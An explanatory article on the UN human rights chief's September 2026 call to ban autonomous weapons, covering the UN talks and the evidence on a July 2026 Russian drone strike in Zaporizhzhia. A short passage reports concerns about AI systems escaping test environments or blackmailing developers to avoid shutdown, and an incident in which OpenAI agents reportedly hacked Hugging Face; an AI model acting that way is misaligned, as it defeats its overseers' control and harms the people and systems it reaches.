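# The UN human rights chief's call to regulate autonomous weapons after their reported use in Ukraine (September 2026)

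## What autonomous weapons are and how the UN deals with them

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement in *HRC63* (2026), his speech at the opening of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session in Geneva. He cited reports that Russia had already used such weapons in Ukraine. Türk's office cannot impose a ban; that is up to states, which have argued for more than a decade about what a ban should cover.

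### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without a human carrying out those steps. States have not agreed on a definition, as UN News noted in *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* in May 2025, but most definitions in use are roughly similar to this one.

In the simplest case, a pilot flies the drone the whole way. The pilot watches a live video feed, searches for the truck, decides that it is military and steers until impact. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed Ukrainian drone operators for its early 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The operators put the success rate of most missions with small, cheap drones at 10 to 15 percent, and that of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent.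 The signal can lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck harder to hit.

Final-stage guidance is software that steers a drone through its last seconds onto a target a human has already chosen. In CSIS's account of VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds the target on the video feed, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The software then flies the drone to the point the pilot selected. If the radio link survives, the pilot can still adjust its course with a control stick, for instance towards a tank's thinnest armour. According to Breaking Defense (2025), software of this kind covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres. CSIS put the success rate with it at around 70 to 80 percent, which may be generous because its interviewees included firms that make drone technology.

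The lock can also fail, even when a human is involved in the attack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

The crew could instead send the drone to a stretch of road with no particular truck in mind. The drone's software would search the area, and the drone would attack whatever matched a stored description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, calls this description a "target profile" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It might be the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The crew does not know which truck the drone will hit, or exactly when or where.

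Only this last drone is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Software that navigates, or that locks onto a target someone has already picked, does not make a weapon autonomous. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers landmines, which go off in response to whoever or whatever triggers their sensors, and some of the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Armies have used such weapons for years. Except for mines, they have used them mostly against missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching who can intervene. A drone that searches for trucks along an inhabited road is a much riskier use of the same principle.

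Everyday usage is looser than this, and so is some expert usage. CSIS itself calls it a "fully autonomous strike" when a VGI-9 drone loses its link after the pilot has locked it onto a target, although this is only final-stage guidance. A later CSIS paper, *Defining Autonomy*, finds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but then describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. A report of an "autonomous drone" therefore doesn't establish whether a person or the software selected the target.

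Some weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous or human-controlled. The Ukrainian firm ZIR sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that detects infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks and can lock onto them from a kilometre away. If a pilot reviews and approves a target the software has marked, a human has formally chosen it, but a pilot with only two seconds to decide may exercise little judgement. CSIS reported that ZIR was working towards a drone that could find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication.

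### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

Jamming floods a drone's radio frequencies with powerful noise, which blocks the pilot's commands and the drone's video. A piloted drone that loses its link usually crashes. CSIS described two Russian methods: portable jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around something valuable, and large transmitters that disrupt much wider areas.

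Final-stage guidance works well against a small jammer, because the pilot can lock onto the truck from outside the jammed area and the drone can then cross it without a signal. It is less useful against a large jammer, since the link may go dead before the pilot has found a truck to lock onto. VGI-9 has a partial remedy, a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area and the pilot can take over again. If the jamming extends beyond the drone's range, the army can accept losing the drone or let software look for the target. Hills and the curvature of the Earth also cut radio links.

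Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and its officers told CSIS that their main aim was to get people out of direct combat. According to CSIS, an attack by a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the strike.

A drone can also get around jamming with the pilot still in control by trailing a hair-thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without radio. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had trouble using machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and scaled up cable drones instead. These now make up 70 percent of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026). In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Norwegian for "Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine"), Valle (2026) judged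 that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly something armies would want. Valle wrote in June that pilots in Ukraine were still flying drones by hand up to the last stretch.

So jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate, but does not force them to automate fully. That reason is strongest at long range, where controlling a drone by cable is impractical. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that lock on to targets autonomously in the final phase of flight, used against supply lines more than 100 kilometres away. It also describes new variants of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones with onboard target recognition. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since the cheapest version of one Ukrainian guidance module sells for 150 dollars.

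Jamming also undermines the usual safeguard, a human supervisor who can call off the attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, such a supervisor needs an understanding of the situation, enough time, and a means of stepping in, such as a communication link. An army that chooses autonomy because it expects to lose that link can also expect its supervisors to be unable to call off an attack.

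### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what an army may attack and how. Three of its rules come up throughout the debate, and the truck example can illustrate all of them.

- **Distinction:** an army may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians or their property, so the pilot may hit the army truck and must leave the baker's van alone.
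- **Proportionality:** even a lawful target is off limits if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, so the pilot may not destroy one supply truck while it stands beside a full bus.
- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or carry out an attack must do what they feasibly can to spare civilians, so a pilot who sees children walk up to the truck breaks off.

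A human pilot can apply all three while watching the screen, but with an autonomous weapon much of that judgement has to come earlier. The ICRC argues that a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, including any reasonably foreseeable changes. That may be manageable for an hour over open sea, but it is much harder over a village.

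It also depends on the target. A tank is a military object wherever it is, but a pickup truck becomes one only through its use, and a pickup full of ammunition can look just like one full of potatoes. People are harder still to classify, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight immediately gains protection from attack, and a weapon using a target profile based on shape or heat may not detect the change.

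Few participants in the UN talks dispute that these rules apply, and the parties to the main weapons convention reaffirmed in 2019 that they do. The parties disagree about whether the existing rules are enough.

### Who does what at the UN

Türk heads the UN human rights office, whose work he described in his speech as monitoring and documenting violations and giving states technical help. He can investigate, publish and make appeals, but his appeals are not binding. He gave the speech to the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that passes resolutions and can order inquiries but does not write weapons treaties. The United States, a major military power, disengaged from the council in 2025, Farge reported for Reuters.

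The Secretary-General, António Guterres, leads the whole UN. He has pressed for a ban for years and set 2026 as the target date, but he, too, must rely mainly on persuasion.

The General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote, and each of the 193 member states has one vote. Its First Committee deals with disarmament and sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly. These resolutions are recommendations, but a majority can use them to start a process. Resolution 79/62, for example, led to two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told UN News at the time that states were "not yet negotiating", which she called a problem.

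Most of the detailed work has happened in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States concluded this treaty in October 1980, and it took effect in December 1983, according to UN News' *Experts wrap up Geneva session on inhumane weapons treaty* (2005). The convention itself contains general provisions, while its five protocols contain the restrictions. Each protocol covers a particular kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. The ICRC points to Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, as a case in which states banned a weapon before armies had used it widely. Many states would like a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

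Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led the CCW's discussions on lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), every CCW party is a member, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend. The group can draft and recommend, but the parties themselves make decisions about a treaty, above all at their main meeting, the Review Conference, which normally takes place every five years.

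The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes if no party objects. A single objection blocks it, even if the other 127 parties are in favour. The rule applies to the group's reports, the mandates that keep it going and any decision to start negotiating a protocol. Le Poidevin reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules. Either could block a protocol alone.

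The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the New York consultations in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that he would rather take longer and keep everyone on board than get a quick result with little support among the major military powers, all of which are among the CCW's 128 parties. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the reluctant states will eventually move. If they do not, in den Bosch told Le Poidevin, some countries may pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere. States did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which they agreed outside the CCW and which Russia, China and the United States never joined.

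### The talks up to 2025

The CCW's parties first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A Review Conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

In 2018 the group agreed on ten general guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2019 it added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven. By then the group was considering four options: a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it), a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no new measures. It could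 not agree on which to choose, and it failed to reach consensus on the substantive report it was due to give the Review Conference in December 2021.

In 2023 the parties all agreed that the group should draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and report to the next Review Conference at the end of 2026, finishing a year early if possible. This wording let states work on the content of possible rules while putting off the question of whether they would be legally binding.

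In den Bosch turned this into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each session. It had five parts: a working description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility. In den Bosch told the New York meeting that delegations disagreed about whether the description should include existing defensive systems and whether it should cover only lethal weapons.

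The other sticking point was how much human involvement the law requires. The draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the requirement to differ between a ship's missile defence and a drone over a town. In den Bosch asked the delegates whether an operator who merely takes the device out of its box has intervened. He said "Probably not", but could not point to an agreed standard.

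By September 2025, 42 states had declared that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the draft "rolling text", as Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). They made up about a third of the CCW's parties, but a single objection can block a decision in that forum. The expert group missed its target of finishing early and, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, had two sessions left in 2026. The second was due to end on 4 September, three days before Türk spoke.

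## What Volker Türk said on 7 September 2026

Türk spoke for about half an hour, on subjects from the war in Sudan to the cost of housing. He spent two sentences on autonomous drones, in the part about Ukraine. He said he was "horrified by reports" that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. He added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too, and joined calls for "the urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement".

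Türk attributed both factual claims to reports and did not say that his office had confirmed them. He criticized Russia more strongly than Ukraine, which makes sense if Russia has killed people with autonomous weapons and Ukraine has run tests. The ban he asked for would cover both armies' drones.

People following the speech through the news could easily have missed this passage. The UN's Geneva newsroom, UNOG Newsroom, left it out of its edited version, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, but kept the lines on Ukraine just before it. Reuters' story, which Citizen Digital ran as *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, mentioned the drones well down the page. The UN's own news report, which Global Issues ran as *AI*, also led with artificial intelligence and mentioned the drones later.

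### The date and the evidence

Türk's "last month", said on 7 September, means August, and Farge's Reuters story also dates the deaths to August. However, the strike Türk seems to have meant took place on 6 July. According to AFPBB News' *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026), a Japanese version of an AFP story, the New York Times reported in August that an AI-guided Russian drone had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July.

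Türk probably confused the month the article was published with the month of the attack. He could have meant a second strike, but the number of dead is the same, and neither Reuters nor UN News named an attack in August. The mistake matters mostly because it could lead people to count two lethal strikes by autonomous drones when the public reports describe one.

Farge noted that Reuters had not independently verified the reports. On 25 August, UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls* had also referred to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield, and PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* noted that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed any such use. Türk's word, "horrified", was stronger than his colleagues' language, but the evidence he cited was a press report.

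Russia's mission in Geneva did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Mikhail Melekh spoke for Russia in a general debate later in the session, according to the speaker list in the United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). The list gives only names, so it doesn't show whether he responded to Türk's remarks on the drones.

### A ban or regulation

AFP wrote in its Japanese headline that the UN human rights chief had asked for regulation, but in the first sentence of the same article that he had asked for a ban.

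A ban forbids a weapon no matter how carefully an army uses it, as the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers does. Regulation leaves the weapon lawful but sets conditions on its use. For the drone that searches a road for trucks, a regulation might limit the search to an hour and to a stretch of road without houses, and require a radio link so that someone can call off the attack.

People often use "regulation" to include bans. Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) used the word for an appeal that the UN and the Red Cross made in August. The draft rules in Geneva also had both parts, and Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch on 1 September, praised their "structure of prohibitions and regulations" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). So the headline isn't exactly wrong, but a reader who saw only the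 headline would think Türk had asked for less than he did.

Türk joined existing calls and made no proposal of his own, so it is hard to say how much he was asking for. Farge took him to be referring to the talks in Geneva. But his wording is very close to that of an October 2023 joint appeal by Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. According to UN News (2023), they wanted international law to prohibit "machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". When they renewed their appeal in August 2026, they did not call for a blanket ban, according to PBS. If Türk was joining this appeal, he was not asking states to outlaw every autonomous weapon.

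Türk's sentence would make a poor treaty clause if taken literally. It is too broad because it would also cover landmines and some of the guns that protect warships, a problem the 2023 version partly avoids with the word "discretion". It is also too narrow, because somebody always launches the weapon. According to AFP's summary of the July strike, a human operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software then picked out what looked like a propane tank. A lawyer for the Russian army could argue that a human was involved, so the ban would not cover the attack that horrified Türk. In den Bosch raised the same difficulty when he asked delegates whether taking a device out of its box counts as intervening. A usable rule has to specify what the human must know and do.

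This explains why states can share Türk's alarm and still argue for years over a text, though it is not a serious criticism of two sentences in a half-hour speech.

### The demand for guarantees on AI

Later in the speech, Türk discussed artificial intelligence in more detail. He shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He considers an AI system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late".

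He said he would write to AI companies in the coming days and urge them to take the steps within their control. He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on at least some red lines. He also asked for independent verification and much closer security cooperation within the industry. He credited some recent progress, including a new international scientific panel on AI and South Korea's work on AI governance. But he complained that "a handful of men", whom he did not name, had almost unlimited power over the technology.

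Türk did not elaborate on the dangers. A spokesperson for his office told Reuters that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform for AI models.

Türk did not connect the drones to his warning about AI, although the UN News report puts them side by side. He didn't mention AI in the passage on drones or weapons in the passage on AI, and the two problems are quite different. He worries that an advanced AI system will do something its developers never wanted, whereas an autonomous drone that finds a target and destroys it is doing what its army built it to do. The drone's software can also be fairly simple and cheap, as the 150-dollar guidance module from Ukraine shows. A promise from OpenAI or Google to test its models more carefully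 would do nothing about a drone that a Russian factory has fitted with its own target recognition. Dealing with such drones takes rules for armies, which only states can agree on.

In both demands, Türk wants people to keep control over a machine's most dangerous actions, and he thinks governments have waited too long. Verification is also a problem for both. An inspector can't tell from the outside of a drone whether its software only tracks a target the pilot chose or also searches for targets by itself.

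### His statements in June and November

Türk had raised the subject before the July strike. On 15 June, presenting his annual report to the council, he said that the UN had warned against lethal autonomous weapons for many years and that "this reality is now upon us". According to BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes': UN* (2026), which carried AFP's report, he called on states to regulate these weapons urgently and to require human control in law. He also wanted the law to hold somebody accountable for an unlawful killing even when software picked the victim.

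Much of the June speech was about drones in general, which Türk said were creating "a new circle of hell" in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Ford (2026), in *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones*, reported Türk's figure of more than 1,000 civilians killed by drones in Sudan since the start of the year. Ford also wrote of "autonomous weapons systems such as drones", a phrase that does not distinguish autonomous drones from piloted ones. The Sudanese figure covers drone attacks of any kind, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented deaths for which a pilot chose the target.

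In June the reports had him asking for regulation, and in September he asked for a prohibition. That may look like a change of mind after the reports from Zaporizhzhia, but "regulate" was the news agency's word and may well have included bans. His statement of 13 November, three days before the Review Conference opened, is a better guide to his position because it is more specific. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) summarised it. Türk urged states to agree on a treaty quickly, because the technology was moving fast and could soon be widely accessible. No machine, he said, must ever have "the power to decide whether a human being survives or dies". He asked for two prohibitions:

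- on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice;
- on weapons whose functions and effects their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control.

This is much closer to wording a lawyer could apply. It no longer depends on the phrase "without human involvement", and it allows a ship's missile defences as long as the crew understands and controls them. It also changes how the July strike would be judged. According to AFP's summary, the software was targeting a gas tank, not a person. It is debatable whether a drone that searches for gas tanks at a petrol station, where people fill their cars, targets people "in practice". The second prohibition seems to fit better if the crew could not predict which target the drone would select once it arrived.

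Türk kept up his criticism of the AI industry that month. While the conference was still meeting, he said AI was being run in an almost medieval way, according to Euronews' *BM insan hakları şefi Türk* (2026).

### Why a human rights office speaks about weapons

The Geneva talks deal mainly with international humanitarian law, which is not the specialty of Türk's office. UN News (2025) reported substantial concerns that autonomous weapons also violate human rights law, because they remove human judgement from warfare.

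The main legal basis is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty to which Russia, Ukraine and the United States are all parties. Article 6 protects the right to life and forbids states to take anyone's life arbitrarily. The right still applies in wartime, but soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so "arbitrarily" has a different meaning in combat than in peacetime. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. An attack that breaks that law's rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions can therefore also violate the right to life.

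In 2018, the Human Rights Committee, 18 independent experts who monitor the covenant, applied this to autonomous weapons in General Comment 36, its detailed interpretation of Article 6. The committee wrote that weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use complies with Article 6 and other international law.

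By using the word "unless", the committee put the burden of proof on the state that wants autonomous weapons to show in advance that it can use them lawfully, but did not declare them illegal. A government could accept this and argue that its own drone passes the test. So when Türk calls for a prohibition, he is asking for a new rule, not just for states to obey the covenant. General comments are also not binding in themselves, although courts and governments take them seriously as a reading of the treaty.

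Even if the law of armed conflict decides whether a killing in combat is lawful, human rights law still matters after the attack and outside war. General Comment 36 calls on states to investigate suspected unlawful killings in armed conflict, and investigators can hardly do that if nobody can reconstruct why the software chose its target. Human rights law also governs the police, who may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat. The CCW is a treaty about armed conflict, so a protocol to it might not cover police who use autonomous drones to guard a border or break up a protest.

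In resolution 51/22, the UN Human Rights Council took up the human rights implications of new military technology. A later study for the council includes security forces, as well as armies, in the military domain. The study also notes that such technology is not always a weapon, since much of it comes from advances in fields such as AI and neuroscience.

Türk also made a moral argument in November, saying that machines do not understand the value of a human life and cannot weigh a situation as a person can. One objection is that an artillery shell doesn't understand the value of life either, and that soldiers who fire at a map coordinate never see whom they kill. The usual answer is that a person chose the coordinate and can be asked why. This answer is stronger against a drone that roams over a wide area than against one that a crew has sent to a single known military site.

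The covenant's reach is also disputed. The committee holds that a state owes this duty to people abroad if its military activities directly and foreseeably affect their lives. That would include civilians at a petrol station in a part of Ukraine Russia does not control. The United States has long maintained that the covenant binds a state only on its own territory.

### What the High Commissioner can do about it

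Türk gave the speech before starting his second term, which Farge called unprecedented. He had won the four-year term in July despite opposition from Russia and the United States. Both countries also oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but that may not be why they opposed him. He criticises both governments over many other things, and in the same speech he demanded accountability for deaths in US immigration custody.

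He has no vote in the CCW, and the states there can ignore him, but his office collects facts on a large scale. On 2 October he told the council that it had verified about 15,280 civilians killed or injured in Ukraine in the first eight months of 2026, 55 percent more than in the same period of 2025. Global Issues' *Ukraine war ‘a human rights catastrophe’ that must end, says Türk* (2026) also reported that the office attributed 89 percent of more than 1,000 documented cases of sexual violence in the war to Russian authorities and 11 percent to Ukraine. Publishing figures against both sides gives Türk some credibility when he criticises the weapons of both.

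He can also put pressure on companies. In September he promised closer scrutiny of the business interests that fuel wars and said his office would not shy away from "exposing the shadow players". His office was already due to publish a list of businesses in Israeli settlements in the West Bank that month. It could, in principle, publish a similar list of firms that supply parts for autonomous drones, although Türk announced no such plan.

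Türk warned in the same speech that chronic underfunding was endangering the UN's treaty bodies, which include the Human Rights Committee.

Autonomous drone strikes are hard to identify, even for the UN human rights office, which is good at counting casualties. Its staff can talk to witnesses, visit the site and establish who died, when and often from what kind of weapon, but the wounds and the crater look the same whether a pilot or the software chose the target. To tell the difference, someone has to recover the drone's electronics or obtain its software.

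## The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

Ukrainian investigators say they recovered a drone's electronics and software after the strike in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported their findings in late August, and most of what the public knows about the strike comes from that article. The findings are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight, and weaker evidence that its software chose the target. They do not suggest that the software was targeting people.

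### The attack

Ukrainian media first covered the attack as an ordinary drone strike. That afternoon the news site KP.UA, citing rescuers, reported that one woman had been killed, at least ten people injured, and a petrol station and several cars damaged. By the evening another site, Holovne v Ukraini, reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. Neither report mentioned AI. The third person to die was presumably one of the nine injured.

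The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, named the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026), UN monitors estimated that 437 civilians died in the war in Ukraine that July, and the combined number of civilians killed and injured was the highest for any month since May 2022.

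The drone was a Molniya, one of Russia's cheapest attack drones, which a pilot normally flies by radio. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advised Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that Russia had begun using an autonomous version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, also cites an earlier post in which he expected full autonomy in the near future. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that, according to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, the operators were the 50th Varyag brigade and Rubicon, two units that test new Russian drones.

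Nobody has published a count of autonomous Molniyas. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, Beskrestnov said Ukraine shot down 30,000 regular Molniyas a month. Euromaidan Press reported that Russia launched up to ten a day around Zaporizhzhia. Both figures could be right if Russia flies most of its Molniyas elsewhere, but neither shows how many are autonomous.

On 6 July about half a dozen Molniyas flew towards the city together. Their operators had set a petrol station as the destination, and the software was supposed to find the exact point to hit on arrival, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, one drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

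This differs slightly from the first reports, in which Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional administration, said a drone had hit the station's grounds. He may have been imprecise, or a second drone from the group may have come down there.

Russia had been attacking petrol stations for some time, so people had already chosen them as targets before 6 July, whatever part the software played in that day's strike. Gwara Media reported that Beskrestnov had told a Ukrainian technology magazine that another Russian AI drone, the V2U, attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. On 9 July a drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia again, killing one person and injuring three, according to the news agency UNN.

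### What the investigators found

The independent Russian newsroom Meduza lists the evidence in *NYT*, its summary of the article. The items differ a lot in what they can prove.

The drones had no antenna for communicating with an operator, which rules out ordinary radio control. Control through a fibre-optic cable is still possible but seems unlikely, because Beskrestnov said Russia was still testing a cable version of the Molniya, and examiners would probably have noticed the cable equipment. The missing antenna would also fit a drone that flies to a preset point and explodes there, without a pilot and without selecting a target itself.

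Ukrainian officers say air defence crews picked up no radio signals from any drone in the group, but the officers have not published their recordings. Their account is useful because it concerns the flight that killed three people and doesn't rely on wreckage from the explosion.

Without a radio link, only the drone's own computer could use the camera's pictures, which suggests the software was using them to navigate, to find a target, or both. The camera alone would not show this, since a piloted drone needs one too.

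The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian module for robots and image recognition that costs a few hundred dollars. It is powerful enough to recognise objects without outside help, but it can also do simpler jobs. A commentator quoted by United24 Media said that the same module in a Shahed, a larger long-range drone, worked "essentially" as a self-guiding warhead, which sounds like final-stage guidance. *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a Ukrainian general as saying that a Shahed with this module "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". An investigator can't tell from the module alone which of these two descriptions is right.

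The module's unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain. A drone can compare such pictures with the view from its camera to stay on course when satellite navigation is jammed. The pictures are good evidence of autonomous navigation, but not of an autonomous weapon.

The case that a machine chose the target rests almost entirely on the remaining piece of evidence, the code. Ukrainian experts said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. That would be a target profile, and a drone that acts on a target profile is selecting its own targets.

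The code would show what the drone could do, but not necessarily what it did on 6 July. To establish that, an investigator would want a flight log or the last images marked by the software, and the published summaries mention neither. The drone's behaviour doesn't help, because it hit a wall before it reached anything it might have chosen. Even the claim that it was targeting propane tanks seems to be inferred from the list of object types. Meduza gives the tanks as an example, and dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* calls them the "likely" target. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says without qualification that the drone was "initially targeting propane tanks".

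### How far to trust the findings

It is unclear how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that some of the AI drones had exploded, while others had failed to detonate and were largely intact. They showed the newspaper's reporters two wrecks, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each. The wreck of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the article.

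The summaries also disagree about where the modules came from. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider mentions modules from the wreckage of "other" Russian drones. The investigators may have inferred part of the lethal drone's equipment from similar drones, which would be reasonable because the aircraft flew as a group and none of them sent radio signals.

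Everyone who examined the wreckage was on the Ukrainian side. Ukraine wants stricter controls on the chips that reach Russia, and a drone that nobody can jam would give Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, the air defence commander in Zaporizhzhia, a convenient explanation for failing to prevent three deaths. Minaiev described the threat in dramatic terms, telling the New York Times that within a few years people would be living in a "Terminator" movie.

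On the other hand, Beskrestnov had warned about these drones before the deaths, and Ukraine had already found wrecks with a camera and a computer but no antenna, so the Ukrainians did not come up with the explanation afterwards. Inventing it would also have been awkward for Ukraine, which was testing similar weapons itself.

Beskrestnov said that an AI Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia was rigged to destroy itself before anyone could examine it, yet the Russians had left the memory in these modules unencrypted. This is a bit odd, but engineers building an experimental weapon in a hurry might well be inconsistent.

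Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of its kind. She once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, so she is not a complete outsider, but she is not known for exaggerating. In March 2025 she told GZERO journalist Nover that full autonomy was still "really far" from the battlefield. Her change of mind gives her assessment some weight, although it is an expert's opinion rather than the result of a separate examination.

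Outsiders have confirmed only which computer was in the two wrecks that New York Times reporters saw, not what software it was running. In July, TechRadar pointed out that no independent laboratory had publicly identified the chip in a recovered Molniya. In August, Nvidia looked at the newspaper's photographs and confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin.

No outside laboratory appears to have published an examination since then. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo wrote about it, and Reuters had still not verified the reports when Türk cited them in September.

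Some later accounts dropped the caveats. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the strike among the first "confirmed" cases. It also says the drone chose and struck the petrol station, but people chose the station and the drone missed its intended target. In November, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) stated as fact that autonomous machines had killed the three civilians. It linked to a September Guardian briefing whose headline was instead about the AI company Anthropic's finding that Russian developers had used AI to build attack-drone software.

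Ukraine could clear up much of the doubt by giving an outside laboratory a complete copy of the memory and a record of which wreck it came from. It may not want to, because the same data could reveal to Russia what Ukraine has learned about defending against these drones.

### No pilot, a chosen object, a decision to kill

"A fully autonomous drone killed three people" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

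The drone probably had no pilot in control at the end. The missing antenna and the silent radio both support this, and no other explanation fits them as well.

It can also mean that the machine chose which object to attack. The code supports this reading if the experts described it correctly, but the answer also depends on what the target was. If it was the petrol station, a human selected it and the software only had to find a good spot to hit. Some cruise missiles have done something similar for years. The British-French Storm Shadow compares its camera view with a stored picture of the building it was sent to destroy.

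If the target was a propane tank, the software seems to have selected it, because no human had picked out a particular tank. A stored picture shows one building that an officer has already chosen, while a target profile fits any object of the right type, even one the crew has never seen. The choice was narrow, however. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, noted that operators still appeared to program the mission, the route and the general target area. In his interview with the technology magazine, Beskrestnov described a much wider order, to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse the drone detects. This difference affects whether the Zaporizhzhia drone fits the description of autonomous weapons that states agreed on in September.

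According to the investigators, the software was looking for objects such as tanks of gas, and the three people died because the drone crashed on the way. Nothing in the published findings supports the most alarming interpretation, that the machine decided to kill people. Nobody has shown that the autonomy caused the crash. A pilot watching live video might have steered around the building or broken off the attack on seeing people below, but piloted drones also often hit the wrong thing.

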